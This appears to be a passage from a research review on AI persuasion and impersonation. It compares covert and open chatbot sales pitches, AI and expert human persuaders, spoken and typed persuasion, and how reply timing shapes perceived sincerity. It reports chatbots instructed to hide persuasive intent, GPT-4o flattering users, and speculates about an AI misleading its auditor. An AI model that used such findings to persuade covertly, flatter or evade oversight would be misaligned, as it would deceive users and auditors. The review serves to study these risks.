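The models in the petition experiments had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much influence a persuader loses by hiding its intent. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a Kindle book to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored without telling participants which books these were, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

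| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

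Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and the reported score is the average over everyone.

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference on its own, and the 4.4-point gap between them could be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points. The researchers didn't test a search page with AI-written sales copy for the sponsored books, so a fixed pitch might have worked about as well as a conversational one.

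Telling the chatbot to hide its intent cut the share of people choosing sponsored books from 61.2% to 40.7%. Chance alone would produce 20%, so the open sales pitch redirected about 41 choices in every hundred and the hidden one about 21. The detection score also fell by about half. To make the same number of extra sales with the hidden version, a seller would therefore have to approach about twice as many customers, and about as many in total would correctly spot the promotion.

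Hiding the sales pitch also helped less than one might expect, because only 22.3% of people reported any bias in the ordinary version, compared with 14.6% for the hidden one. A seller who could tolerate a few complaints would have little reason to give up half the effect. Hiding looks more worthwhile for someone who must avoid making one particular person suspicious, such as an AI system trying to mislead its auditor. But these detection rates come from people shopping for a book, and may not apply to an auditor who is looking for deception.

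The persuasion didn't depend on secrecy, either. With a warning and labels, 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. Disclosure can prevent deception about whom the chatbot works for, but it seems to leave most of the chatbot's influence in place.

Persuasion didn't seem to make people value their books less. When the researchers offered $1 in exchange for the book, only 30% to 39% of each group kept it, with no clear difference between people who had faced a persuasive chatbot and everyone else. Learning which books were sponsored then lowered that share by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot. Persuading someone to pick one of two novels they might enjoy is probably much easier than changing a settled belief, and an eight-week field experiment with covert political persuasion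 found little effect.

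## Does speech add anything to typed conversation?

In all the experiments described so far, people typed to the AI. Speaking with it would probably change their political opinions by about as much, or perhaps slightly less, because an AI can write far more in a few minutes than it can say. The evidence is indirect, because none of the AI persuasion experiments below randomly assigned people to speak or type with the same system. They also measured opinions and small donations, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a caller uses a relative's voice to steal money.

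A study of typed chat tested what an AI loses when it has to communicate at a human pace.

### AI against expert humans in typed chat

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. In the first three, either an AI or a human tried to convince the persuadee of a position on UK policy. The researchers told the six AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was a human or an AI.

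The researchers looked for humans who might win. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and invited 87 of the best performers back. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and paid them for about eight hours of research. They also hired 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations with the public. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

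| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, in which AI did slightly better than its average across all three.

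AI beat every human group, and no individual human had a higher estimated effect than AI's average. The best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the first two experiments. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from -0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped.

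The fourth experiment used real money. Canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £820,000 for Save the Children over seven years, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

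The typed format probably put the human persuaders at a disadvantage, since canvassers usually make their case aloud. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting, and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but the researchers acknowledge that the rules may have slowed people down.

Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the same policies again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. If spoken persuasion fades in the same way, a difference of a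 point or two between speech and text would be almost impossible to detect by then.

The follow-up also provides some evidence against the idea that AI persuades better by rushing people. Long messages that arrive instantly may leave people less opportunity to think of objections, but opinions formed with little thought tend to fade faster. If rushing explained AI's advantage, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' effect. Instead, AI kept about 14% of its effect, while humans kept about 5%.

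### What the AI lost when it slowed down

The second experiment included a version of the AI that had to write like a debater. The platform delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, with some random variation. Length was harder to control because the models followed word-count instructions only loosely. The researchers reset the target each day based on the length of the messages so far, and the final average was 55 words. The unrestricted AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second.

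The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one (interval 2.8 to 5.5). It was as persuasive as the coached debaters (difference 0.0, interval -1.7 to 1.6). People didn't leave the slowed AI sooner, since conversations with the two versions lasted 6.4 and 6.5 turns.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the slowed AI did worse because it delivered less information. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. On a 0–100 scale, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking with it fell by 6 or 7.

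Claim density also correlated with persuasion across 13 groups of conversations from the first two experiments, some with humans and some with AI. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (an R² of 0.89). Counting only the accurate claims lowered this to 75%. The fit is strong, but it is based on only 13 points, each an average, and the groups differed in more than their number of claims.

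The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which fits the theory badly because, judging by the figures on coaching, they made only about 4.6 claims per conversation to the AI's 12. Either the debaters had some other advantage, or extra claims matter less than the overall pattern suggests. In an analysis that included the slowed AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, although the interval just included zero.

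The researchers changed reply delay and message length together, so finding out which change hurt the AI's performance would require two more versions, one that sends short messages instantly and one that sends long messages after a wait. The first would be more relevant to live speech. Saying 55 words at 150 words a minute takes 22 seconds, so a voice assistant keeps its replies fairly short, and it starts them with almost no delay. Comparing a 92-second delay with one of under a second also provides little evidence about the effect of cutting a delay from two seconds to half a second.

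### A rough estimate for speech

These results come from typed chat, so they allow only a guess at how persuasive the same AI would be if it spoke, which nobody has tested.

As estimated earlier, an AI speaking 150 words a minute for half of a 14-minute conversation would say about 1,050 words. It would make about 20 claims at the unrestricted AI's rate per word, or about 36 at the slowed AI's rate.

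The next step is to convert claims into percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, which means that each doubling adds the same amount. The slowed AI made 12 claims and moved people by about 9.7 points, while the unrestricted AI made 37 and moved them by about 13.9. A logarithmic curve through those two results is:

effect ≈ 9.7 + 3.7 × ln(claims ÷ 12)

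Each doubling of the number of claims then adds about 2.6 points. Twenty claims would move people by 11.6 points and 36 by 13.8, so a spoken version would move them by about 12 to 14 points. It would be up to about two points less persuasive than the unrestricted typed AI, but still more persuasive than the slowed one.

In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues recorded spoken conversations with an AI. The conversations averaged 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, or about 126 words a minute for both speakers together, including pauses. At that pace, an AI that spoke half the words in a 14-minute conversation would say about 880. Their AI was limited to roughly 90 words per reply, so one without a limit might say more.

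The AI might also get less than half the speaking time. Valli (2026), in *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, compared 252 interviews in which people answered an AI by voice, by typing or by whichever they preferred. Those who spoke used 236% more words than those who typed. An AI trying to persuade someone may not want long answers the way an interviewer does, but a talkative target could still leave it with a third of the conversation.

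| Case | AI's words per conversation | Claims | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, slowed (measured) | 350 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Typed, unrestricted (measured) | 1,900 | 37 | 13.9 |
| Spoken, half the time at 150 words a minute | 1,050 | 20–36 | 12–14 |
| Spoken, half the words at the pace Frantzi and colleagues recorded | 880 | 17–30 | 11–13 |
| Spoken, a third of the words at that pace | 590 | 11–20 | 9–12 |

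In the last case, the spoken AI might do no better than the slowed typed one.

The estimate also assumes that speech is as dense as writing. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), spoken debates ran to 762 words, nearly twice the length of typed ones. They were also more repetitive, with many phrases such as "I think" and "you know". An AI doesn't have to talk like this, but a deceiver who wants it to pass for human might add hesitations and filler, which would leave less time for claims.

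Listeners may also miss some of what they hear, because they can't reread it. If someone took in only half of the claims, the effect would be 2.6 points smaller under the formula. Thirty-six claims in a 14-minute call is one every 23 seconds, including the time when the other person is talking, and many people would probably lose track.

Rapport could push the estimate the other way. A voice that made the AI seem warmer or more trustworthy might easily add 2.6 points, which would make up for half the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Schroeder, Kardas and Epley whose title says that speech reveals "a more thoughtful mind in the midst of disagreement". If so, people could be more willing to consider an opponent's case when they hear it spoken.

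Rapport didn't help the human persuaders much in typed chat. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. However, rapport is hard to build with a stranger in typed chat, and the persuaders chose their own approach rather than being randomly assigned one.

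The number of claims a speaker makes may not matter much for getting people to act. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 across the eight strategies between how much people said they learned and how much their opinions changed. The correlation between learning and signing was -0.16, indistinguishable from zero. A caller who wants a signature or a payment might therefore lose little by having fewer words.

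The same arithmetic suggests that speech would help human experts more than AI. The coached debaters typed about 280 words per conversation, or one claim for every 60 words. At that rate, they would make about 17 claims in 1,050 spoken words, close to the lower estimate for AI. They would no longer have a minute and a half to compose each reply, but competitive debaters train to recall facts without that time. So AI could be nearly as persuasive aloud as in writing and still lose most of its lead over human experts. That would matter more to a campaign deciding whether to replace its staff than to a fraudster, who could run thousands of AI callers but can't hire thousands of champion debaters.

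### Experiments with AI that talks

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that could take in and produce speech directly, says the model responded to audio in 320 milliseconds on average, similar to a person. OpenAI measured how far the model's voice could shift the hypothetical party preferences of more than 3,800 participants in US states where the Senate race wasn't close. Some participants listened to an audio clip and others had a live conversation, with either the AI or a human as the speaker.

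The AI's clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. The AI's effects had almost disappeared a week later, when OpenAI surveyed people again and measured 0.8% for AI conversations and -0.72% for AI clips.

Each percentage compares the AI with humans in the same format, so the AI's lower percentage in conversation doesn't mean it was less persuasive there than in a recording. For example, if a human recording moved people by 4 points and a human conversation moved them by 6, the AI's recording would have moved them by 3.1 points and its conversation by 3.9.

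OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as low for voice and medium for text, but these ratings don't show that voice was less persuasive, because the two tests measured different outcomes and compared the AI with different people. The text test measured opinions on selected political topics and compared AI-written articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI did better than the writers in three of twelve comparisons, though not overall, and only marginally reached the medium level.

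The voice test counts against a simple version of the threshold view, in which human-like response times are enough to make an AI unusually persuasive. GPT-4o had them in 2024 and was still less persuasive than a person. By 2026, AI was much more persuasive than people in typed chat. Two likely reasons for the difference between these results are that models improved and that an AI can't deliver information five or ten times as fast as a person when both are speaking. Repeating the 2024 test with a current model would help separate these explanations.

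In a more recent study, Frantzi and colleagues asked 616 UK adults whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of them then spoke with an AI for up to 12 minutes and could interrupt it as they would a person. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead. The experiment used GPT-4o as a text model, with a separate program reading its replies aloud. For some participants, the researchers told the AI to maintain one side of the question if it could, but they never told it to persuade anyone.

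When the AI argued that feminism hadn't gone far enough, it moved people 0.96 points towards that view, which would be 9.6 points on a 0–100 scale. When it argued the opposite, it moved them 0.38 points the other way. An AI with no assigned side still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, typed conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's views by roughly 9 or 10 points. Speech therefore doesn't seem to stop a model from changing minds. The comparison can't show which format works better, because the studies differed in their topics, instructions and control groups.

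GPT-4o argued both sides in the same voice, so the system and voice alone can't explain the gap between them. It introduced facts or examples in 98% of the conversations where it argued "not far enough" and 88% of those where it argued "too far". The difference was larger when people disagreed with it. It addressed their stated reasons 83% of the time when arguing "not far enough" but only 25% of the time when arguing "too far", where it more often hedged or changed the subject. This fits the idea that content and adaptation account for much of the persuasive effect in both speech and text. But GPT-4o may have had better arguments for one side, and some people may have been reluctant to tell researchers that feminism had gone too far.

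In about nine out of ten conversations, the AI flattered the person, either by praising their views or by softening its disagreement until it hardly challenged them. Frantzi and colleagues found that people rated these conversations as more persuasive, but their opinions didn't move detectably more than in conversations without flattery. Because few conversations lacked flattery, the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect on opinions could be as large as 5 points in either direction on a 0–100 scale.

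The gender of an AI's voice doesn't seem to matter. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, describes an experiment in which 4,300 US adults debated politics by phone with an AI caller. The AI was about equally persuasive with a male or female voice. The voice's gender also had no detectable effect on any outcome in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*. Both studies used strangers' voices, so the results don't show how a familiar voice would affect people.

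According to Frantzi and colleagues, there is little evidence comparing how persuasive voice and text agents are. A simple experiment is missing, in which researchers would randomly assign people to speak or type with the same model for the same number of minutes, then measure their opinions. A third group could speak to the AI but read its replies, which would separate the effect of hearing the AI from the effect of talking to it.

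### Video and listening

Research on human persuaders gives some idea of what a voice and a face can add. A 2021 paper by Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues found the small advantage of political video over text mentioned earlier. A 2025 field experiment on video conversations by Santoro, Broockman and colleagues found no gain from attentive listening. Hackenburg and colleagues cite both studies.

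The second result is evidence against the idea that rapport makes live AI much more persuasive. People in those conversations could see and hear a good listener, but this didn't increase persuasion. The first result concerns fixed messages, so it can't show what live video adds. Both studies measured persuasion about political or social issues. Even if the gain there is small, it could be large when the lie is about who is on the screen, because a typed message can't provide a face or a voice as false evidence.

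Speech could also help a deceiver by getting the target to reveal more. People who spoke in Valli's interviews used more than three times as many words as those who typed, but raised only 28% more themes. The two groups reported similar willingness to open up. Most participants (55%) said they would rather type, partly for privacy. So a voice call would probably give a manipulator somewhat more information, if the target agreed to talk.

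### Attachment over four weeks

In deceptions that depend on a relationship built over weeks, such as romance fraud, the emotional effect of a voice may matter more than how many facts it can deliver. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, tested this by randomly assigning 981 people to type to ChatGPT, talk to it in a neutral, professional voice mode, or talk to it in a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. Participants were supposed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

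After adjusting for time spent, emotional dependence on the chatbot was on average 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who used a voice were also less lonely than those who used text. These differences are small, and they shrank or disappeared among people who used the chatbot more. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text was.

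Adjusting for time may hide part of the voices' effect. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Some of that gap may exist only because listening takes longer than reading. But if a pleasant voice makes people stay longer, and staying longer makes them more dependent, comparing people who spent equal time leaves out this part of the voice's effect. The researchers found that people who spent more time with the chatbot were more dependent on it, though dependent people may also choose to spend more time.

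The engaging voice differed in what it said as well as how it sounded, so even a clear result wouldn't have isolated the effect of its sound. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even when it is not* (2026) uses the same 28-day trial to study a different question, so it isn't a second test of speech against text.

Fang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that a voice by itself creates much attachment. But ChatGPT wasn't pretending to be human or trying to win anyone's affection, and a romance scammer would do both.

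## How people time conversation and what a delay signals

In conversation, people usually start to reply about 200 milliseconds after the other person stops talking. Planning even a single word takes about three times as long, so listeners have to prepare their replies while the other person is still speaking. To pass for a person on the phone, a machine has to come close enough to this timing that nobody notices a difference. People also tend to trust a simple answer less when it comes two seconds late, but there is much less reason to think that cutting a delay from one second to 200 milliseconds makes a speaker more believable.

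### How people know when to speak

People in ordinary conversation don't decide in advance who will talk when, or for how long, yet they rarely talk at once for more than a moment. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, explained this with a short set of rules worked out from recordings. A speaker builds a turn out of units such as a word, a clause or a sentence, and someone else may take over at the end of each unit. If the speaker has chosen who goes next, for example by asking that person a question, that person should start. Otherwise, whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker can carry on to the end of another unit, where the same rules apply.

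For this to work smoothly, listeners have to predict when a unit will end. Sacks and colleagues found replies that began with no gap, which couldn't happen if people always waited until they were sure a sentence was over. The rules also explain why overlap is common but brief. Two people may start early because the first to start gets the turn, or a speaker may add a "dear" or a "please" just as the listener starts to speak. Most overlaps end quickly because they happen where the speaker was about to stop.

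### Gaps across languages

In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Stivers, Enfield and colleagues measured how quickly people answered yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, according to a summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469. In all ten languages, people confirmed what the questioner had suggested faster than they denied it.

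Japanese speakers time their replies less precisely than their average gap of 7 milliseconds suggests. The researchers counted an overlap as a negative gap, so early and late replies nearly cancelled out in the average. They also counted nods and audible breaths as the start of a reply, which makes the gaps shorter than they would be for words alone.

*The intersection of turn-taking and repair* notes that researchers found no significant difference in timing between answers to yes-or-no questions and a random sample of other changes of speaker in Dutch, although these questions could be unusually easy to answer quickly.

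Other studies have found averages outside this range. *Human turn-taking development* cites an investigation of 24 languages with an average gap of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that speakers of Garrwa, an Indigenous Australian language, answered 62 questions after an average of 750 milliseconds, and that about half the silences in their conversations lasted more than 900 milliseconds. The methods differed, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a machine with a fixed delay of half a second would probably seem prompt to some people and hesitant to others.

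### Planning a reply before the question ends

Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, point out that these gaps are too short for people to listen first and plan their reply afterwards. People shown a picture take about 600 milliseconds to start naming it. They spend about 175 of those deciding what to name, 75 finding the word, and 350 working out its sounds and preparing to say them. They take about 900 milliseconds to start a three-word phrase, and about 1,500 to start a sentence about a simple scene, such as a boy kicking a ball.

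Their explanation is that listeners predict where a turn is going, plan a reply early, and hold it back until they hear signs that the speaker is finishing. Suppose someone asks a question that lasts 1,680 milliseconds, which was the average stretch of speech between pauses in a set of phone calls that Levinson and Torreira analysed. If the listener gives a three-word answer after a typical gap, the timeline looks roughly like this:

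| Time since the question began | What the listener does |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts listening and working out what the speaker wants |
| 980 ms at the latest | Starts planning the answer, 700 ms before the question ends |
| 1,180–1,680 ms | Keeps listening for signs of the end, such as a drawn-out last syllable |
| 1,680 ms | Hears the question end |
| 1,880 ms | Starts to answer |

If an answer took 1,500 milliseconds to plan, the listener would have to start planning 380 milliseconds into the question, after hearing less than a quarter of it. This is sometimes possible. *Timing in Conversation* gives the example of a café customer, who knows enough to order after hearing only "What can …?"

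An experiment with quiz questions gives more direct evidence. Each question included a clue that gave away the answer, such as "007", either near the start or at the end. Brain recordings showed signs of speech planning within half a second of the clue, even when the question had a second or more left. These signs were missing when people only had to remember the questions.

Researchers disagree about how early people usually start planning a reply. In another experiment, people did a second task while they listened, and their performance suffered most about 500 milliseconds before the end of the other person's turn. This suggests that people do most of their planning late in the turn. Both results fit the idea that people start planning before the other person finishes.

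### Why waiting for silence doesn't work

Most of the time, people can't be waiting for silence and then replying, although that is the simplest way to build a machine that takes turns. Levinson and Torreira estimate that it takes about 200 milliseconds to recognise a silence, because consonants such as "p" and "t" can contain silences nearly that long. Choosing between two prepared replies and starting to speak takes another 350 milliseconds, for a total of 550. But in the conversations they reviewed, between 70% and 82% of replies came within 500 milliseconds.

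Levinson and Torreira were answering Heldner and Edlund, who had argued that more than 40% of replies came at least 200 milliseconds after the other person stopped, late enough to be reactions to the silence. The estimate of 550 milliseconds suggests that a 200-millisecond cut-off is far too low, though Levinson and Torreira accept that people sometimes react to silence.

People respond more slowly when silence is their only cue that a speaker has finished. In a Dutch experiment, listeners pressed a button when they thought a question was ending. They pressed it about 100 milliseconds after the end if the last word had the usual intonation. They took about 400 milliseconds if the researchers had cut the recording off where the grammar was complete but the intonation wasn't.

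Machines have trouble timing their replies mainly because a long silence doesn't mean the speaker has finished. In one large sample, pauses within a speaker's turn averaged about 140 milliseconds longer than the gaps between speakers. A machine that waited for 300 milliseconds of silence would often cut in on someone who was thinking. One that waited a full second would interrupt less often, but every reply would come at least a second after the speaker finished.

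Backchannels, the short signals such as "mm-hm" that show attention, also make it hard for a machine to time its speech. Levinson and Torreira analysed 348 phone calls in English, about 38 hours of talk. Both people were speaking for only 3.8% of the time, but about 30% of the changes of speaker involved some overlap. Of the 200 overlaps they examined more closely, 73% included a backchannel or a brief word of agreement. A machine that stopped talking whenever it detected a voice would often stop for a listener who only meant "go on". If it always waited for silence before speaking, it couldn't say "mm-hm" during a long story.

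Silence is no more useful for repair, which is how people fix problems with hearing, understanding or taking turns. In one of the recordings that Sacks and colleagues transcribed, a caller gives a surname, the person at the desk says "What?", and the caller repeats it. A machine has to recognise that "What?" is a request for repetition, and it can't tell this from the silence that follows. It also has to recognise unfinished sentences. In about a fifth of the 200 overlaps, one speaker gave up partway through a turn, and silence after such a turn doesn't mean the speaker had finished what they wanted to say.

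### When a gap starts to sound like trouble

People attach meaning to gaps much shorter than a second. Once a gap passes 300 milliseconds, an unqualified yes becomes less likely, and gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome answers. In experiments, listeners started to expect bad news at about 600 milliseconds. Levinson and Torreira give the example of a phone caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answers their own question with "Probably not."

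The conversation analyst Gail Jefferson proposed in 1989 that the "standard maximum" silence in conversation was about one second. She was describing how people behave, so this doesn't mean that a conversation breaks down after a second, or that a listener who takes a pause as a sign of reluctance also suspects a lie.

In 14 experiments with 7,565 people, reported in *Slow Lies*, Ziano and Wang (2020) directly tested whether delayed answers make listeners suspicious. In one, 1,133 people heard recordings of someone saying they had liked a friend's cake or hadn't stolen money from work. The researchers inserted silences before the answers, so the words and tone were the same in every version. Listeners rated the speaker's sincerity from 1 to 7.

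| Delay before the answer | Drop in sincerity compared with no delay |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| 2 seconds | 0.41 |
| 3 seconds | 0.49 |
| 5 seconds | 0.83 |
| 10 seconds | 0.85 |

Ratings fell fairly steadily as the delay grew to five seconds, then levelled off. This fits poorly with a version of the threshold view in which deception becomes much easier as machines approach human timing. Nearly all the improvement came from cutting the delay to one second, with no sign of a jump below that, and GPT-4o already replied in less than a second in 2024. However, the researchers tested no delays between zero and one second, and their data are still consistent with a benefit of about a third of a point in that range.

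Longer delays can make a denial less believable. In another experiment, 562 people watched videos of suspects denying a theft in a police interview. Viewers judged the suspect guilty 40% of the time when the answer came at once, and 73% of the time when it came after about five seconds.

In a later experiment with similar videos, researchers told some viewers to ignore the speed of the answer. Viewers who weren't told this judged slow suspects guilty 75% of the time and fast ones 31%. For those who were, the figures were 60% and 35%, based on the counts for each suspect. (The paper's text gives 41% instead of 35%, apparently because of a typing error.) The instruction cut the gap from 44 percentage points to 25, so warning people about this bias would probably help only partly.

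Ziano and Wang trace the effect to a belief that a slow speaker is holding back a true answer or making up a false one. Other research has found that people do take longer to lie. But a language model doesn't obviously need more time for a false answer than for a true one, so someone who treats a quick answer as a sign of honesty could trust the model for the wrong reason.

A delay makes a speaker seem less sincere, but the effect is much smaller when there is an innocent explanation. When a man denied stealing candy earlier that day, a ten-second delay lowered his sincerity rating by 1.6 points. When the theft had supposedly happened ten years earlier, the same delay lowered it by only about 0.5 points, a drop small enough to be chance, presumably because people thought he was trying to remember. A delay also mattered less when the answer was bad news. A friend who took 15 seconds to call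 a cake "really good" was rated 1.2 points less sincere, but one who took as long to call it "really bad" was rated only 0.4 points less sincere.

In these experiments, onlookers judged one-line answers to simple questions after reading, hearing or watching the exchange. Ziano and Wang expect people to allow more time for harder questions. All the participants were in the United States, Britain or France, and none was talking to a machine. The results show that a long delay can make people doubt a short denial, but not that better timing makes a false claim more believable to someone in a live conversation, particularly when the alternative is a delay of only a second.

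### Quick replies and feeling close

Fast replies can also make two people seem close. In a 2022 study by Emma Templeton and colleagues, both strangers and friends felt more connected when their partners replied quickly. The researchers also played outsiders clips of conversations that were identical except for the gaps, and the outsiders thought the speakers were more connected when the gaps were shorter. Dartmouth's *When People 'Click,' They Respond Faster to Each Other* (2022) presents this as evidence that response time alone affects how connected two people seem. The study doesn't show that faster replies would make the speakers themselves feel closer, because people who get on well may simply talk faster.

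According to the summary reproduced by Bownds in *How fast people respond to each other is a metric* (2022), the study describes fast replies as an "honest signal" because people can't consciously control a gap of less than 250 milliseconds. In PsyPost's *How fast you respond to someone during conversation is a signal* (2022), Templeton argues that people can reply so quickly only if they understand the other person and anticipate where they are going. That explanation fits a later study of strangers, *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, in which people who listened better also replied faster.

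The argument depends on human limits, whereas a machine's speed depends largely on its hardware and design, and it may reply equally fast to everyone. If people respond to its timing as they would to a person's, it could seem attentive without the understanding that makes a fast reply informative between humans. None of these studies tested whether that happens.

Long silences don't always make people feel less close. For *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023) recorded ten-minute conversations between 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends. Each person then watched the video and rated how connected they had felt from moment to moment. Friends had more gaps of over two seconds than strangers. The friends' sense of connection rose slightly going into those gaps, while the strangers' fell.

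Three research assistants who didn't know which pairs were friends then rated 100 clips. They found the strangers' long gaps more awkward than the friends', especially the longest ones. Friends were more likely to laugh during a gap, and strangers were more likely to change the subject after one.

The friends were sitting across a table from each other, where they could see a smile or a thoughtful look during a silence. A caller can't fill a silence that way, and a target who has begun to doubt the voice may no longer be listening as a friend would. This finding therefore may not mean that a slow impostor has more leeway when posing as a relative than as a bank employee.

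### Why slowness means something else in typed chat

In typed chat, people expect the other person to need time to read and write. That probably helps explain why Hackenburg and colleagues' AI seemed more human when its messages were slower and shorter.

*Study: AI Chatbots Deliberately Slow Responses to Boost User Trust*, a news item, describes a 2026 experiment by Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and colleagues in which 240 adults used a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to reply. They rated slower answers as higher in quality even when the content was identical, and Tan suggests that they took the delay as a sign of effort. However, Ziano and Wang cite a 2020 paper that found slow responses reduced trust in predictions from algorithms but not in predictions from people. The effect of a delay may therefore depend on whether people think the machine is working hard or struggling.

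A caller can also give the listener an innocent reason for a silence by blaming a poor connection or asking for a moment to look something up. None of these studies tested such excuses on a live call, but the candy experiment suggests they could work. If so, a machine that took two seconds to answer could avoid some of the suspicion without getting faster.

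## How close speech models come to human timing

By 2026, the fastest speech models could start a reply about 0.4 seconds after a person stopped talking, compared with about 0.2 seconds for people. Some also stop almost at once when interrupted. Speech models are worse at distinguishing a pause for thought from the end of a turn, and the open models that researchers have tested rarely speak up unless someone asks them a question or goes quiet. People usually recognise a machine by its voice or face, sometimes before it has had to reply.

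### Three designs

Suppose someone tells a voice assistant "Move my appointment to", thinks for a second, and adds "Thursday".

A cascade handles spoken conversation with three models in a row. One transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a third reads the reply aloud. ChatGPT's original voice mode worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). A separate detector usually starts the process when it detects enough silence. If it waits half a second, the assistant will start answering when someone pauses longer than that in the middle of a sentence. The transcript also leaves out tone of voice, so the language model can't tell whether the speaker sounds hesitant or confident.

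A turn-based speech model, such as ChatGPT's later Advanced Voice Mode, takes in and produces audio directly. It is faster and has access to the hesitation in the person's voice. But it still relies on silence to decide when a turn is over, so it would probably cut in at the same point.

A full-duplex model divides time into short slices. In each one, it takes in a little of the person's audio and produces a little output, which may be silence, so it doesn't need a turn detector. If the person pauses after "Move my appointment to", which is unfinished, a good full-duplex model would keep producing silence until it heard the rest.

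*An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company AveraLabs that makes these decisions easy to see. Every 80 milliseconds, its language model produces one token, which is either a piece of a word or a timing signal. While the system is silent, it can only stay silent or start a turn. While it is speaking, it can continue, pause or give up the turn. It has to process each 80-millisecond slice before the next one arrives. If a slice took 100 milliseconds to process, the system would fall a quarter of a second behind for every second of conversation.

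Cascades can be full duplex too. Li and Chu (2026) describe one in *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics*. Transcription runs continuously, and the language model, which still works only from text, writes control tokens among its words to keep listening, keep speaking or switch between the two. They trained it on real phone conversations because dialogues written by language models don't reproduce the fine timing of human speech.

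### Where a cascade's time goes

*Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides two of the figures needed for a rough latency budget: a 0.5-second wait for a transcript to settle, and the average of 0.77 seconds that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took to answer the paper's test questions. The other figures below are assumptions about a well-built system.

| Stage | If transcription finishes during the silence | If each step waits for the last |
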